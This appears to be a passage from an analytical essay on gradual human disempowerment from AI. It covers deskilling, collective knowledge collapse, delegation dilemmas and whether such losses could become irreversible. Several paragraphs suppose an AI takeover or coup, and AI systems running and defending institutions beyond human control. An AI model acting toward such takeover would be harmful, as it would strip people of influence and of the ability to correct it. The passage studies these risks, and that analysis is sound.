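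Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters more when people need the skill to understand their situation or act on their values.

### When everyone relies on the same knowledge

Hila describes a prisoner's dilemma over checking AI output that starts from individual habits. Some users keep questioning the AI's answers, and some check only when the stakes are high. Others mainly want to produce more and gradually stop checking because the answers are usually good enough. Each has adapted sensibly to experience, but the errors they miss can reach everyone else.

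Hila writes the benefit of delegating as U(n) = P(n)/C + rn, where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is the added benefit from each additional person who delegates. Once enough people delegate, P falls as n rises.

| Step in the argument | How Hila supports it |
|---|---|
| Some users drift into accepting answers unchecked | A general rule for how users change strategy, with no specific form or data |
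| Individual habits add up to a result for society | Unspecified functions |
| Quality falls once enough people delegate | Assumed |
| Delegating is dominant but worse for everyone | Assumed in the order of the payoffs |
| Shared norms and rules can prevent this | Argued in words |

Falling quality would create a prisoner's dilemma only if the errors also hurt people who check, perhaps because the sources they check against now contain errors too. If errors hurt only the people who skip the checks, those people will start checking again once quality drops far enough. Hila's formula has no payoff for people who check, so it can't show whether errors hurt them. Hila also allows for better outcomes, in which a careful minority survives or organisations require sources and audits.

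In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) derive a shared loss, whereas Hila assumes one. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the Stone Center, an MIT research centre, gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how shares and bonds behave and how much risk they can personally bear. People who study a subject learn both kinds of knowledge and add a little to the general knowledge that others use.

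AI that gives good personal advice gives people less reason to study. If people cut their effort readily enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge can eventually disappear, even though the personal advice remains good. Beyond a certain point, more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off. This is an externality, because even a far-sighted person has little reason to study for everyone else's benefit. The model produces this result even without competition between firms.

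Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model predicting collapse assumes identical people within each generation and no overlap between generations, so no older people are around to pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the results about stability. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, says that collapse isn't guaranteed and calls the evidence partial. Part of that evidence is a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Less sharing on that site doesn't show that programmers know less.

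### Can people correct the problem as it emerges?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can deal with a slow loss of influence as it happens, whereas a coup or a sudden AI takeover may be too late to stop by the time it becomes visible. A gradual problem gives people years to study it, and better AI to help them. The paper therefore suggests leaving much of the work until later.

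This reply is strong when the problem is lost skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that trainees' declining skill shows up in their assessments, and that in principle the remedy is to bring back the missing practice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) finds that the way an AI assistant interacts with users affects how much thinking they hand over to it.

Waiting could even be the best policy for the ten law firms. Suppose each firm can undo a year's step before the losses arrive by spending 2 on extra training. If all ten do so, each gains 3 and spends 2, which leaves it 1 better off than if it had never delegated. But a firm that undoes its step alone spends 2 to save itself 1, so without an agreement no firm will do it, even if they all see the losses coming and know how to prevent them.

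The sceptic's second reply is that people have very strong reasons to keep power. According to the notes, people will go on owning capital after their wages disappear, and will have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. And if AI-made culture harmed some people, others would see them doing badly and copy those who were flourishing.

These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power, though the author accepts that wealth and power could end up with a few people. And property protects people only while the state enforces their rights. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that a worker who loses their savings can still earn wages, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

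The ten law firms also share a strong interest in no longer delegating to AI, yet each continues to do so. In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, another of the paper's authors says that even fully aligned personal AIs wouldn't necessarily solve such problems.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out how people interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, for example, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects the US, the EU and China to take different paths, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of influence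 less likely.

This criticism seems right about the early stages, when employers and governments still need the people who are protesting. It is less reassuring about the later stages, because a strike has little force against an employer that no longer needs the strikers. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and discusses lock-in, which can make early choices hard to undo. For example, the British parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846, and its decision shaped the network from then on.

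### What would have to be irreversible?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation and permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. Depending on AI or temporarily handing over control isn't enough.

By this test, even the collapse of general knowledge might not be permanent. According to the Stone Center, people could recover by temporarily banning AI that acts as a personal agent, then permanently limiting its accuracy. The ban would give them time to rebuild general knowledge, but somebody would need the power to impose it.

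The sceptical replies therefore fail if people lose the ability to correct the outcome before they are ready to act. In the example with 1,000 officials, resistance after 500 replacements can still stop the government if 60% of the remaining officials refuse to work. After 800 replacements, it is too late even if all 200 who remain refuse.

For the loss to be permanent, AI would have to run, repair and defend the main institutions without human help, since otherwise people could still refuse to work. Anyone who still controlled the AI would have to be unwilling to give power back. The loss would also have to reach every major country, because a country whose people had kept their influence could help the others recover.

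Losing a skill is less likely to be permanent on its own, because people can relearn it as long as books and a few practitioners survive, even if that takes a generation. The most dangerous skill to lose is the ability to tell whether an AI's advice is true, because people may need it to notice that anything has gone wrong.
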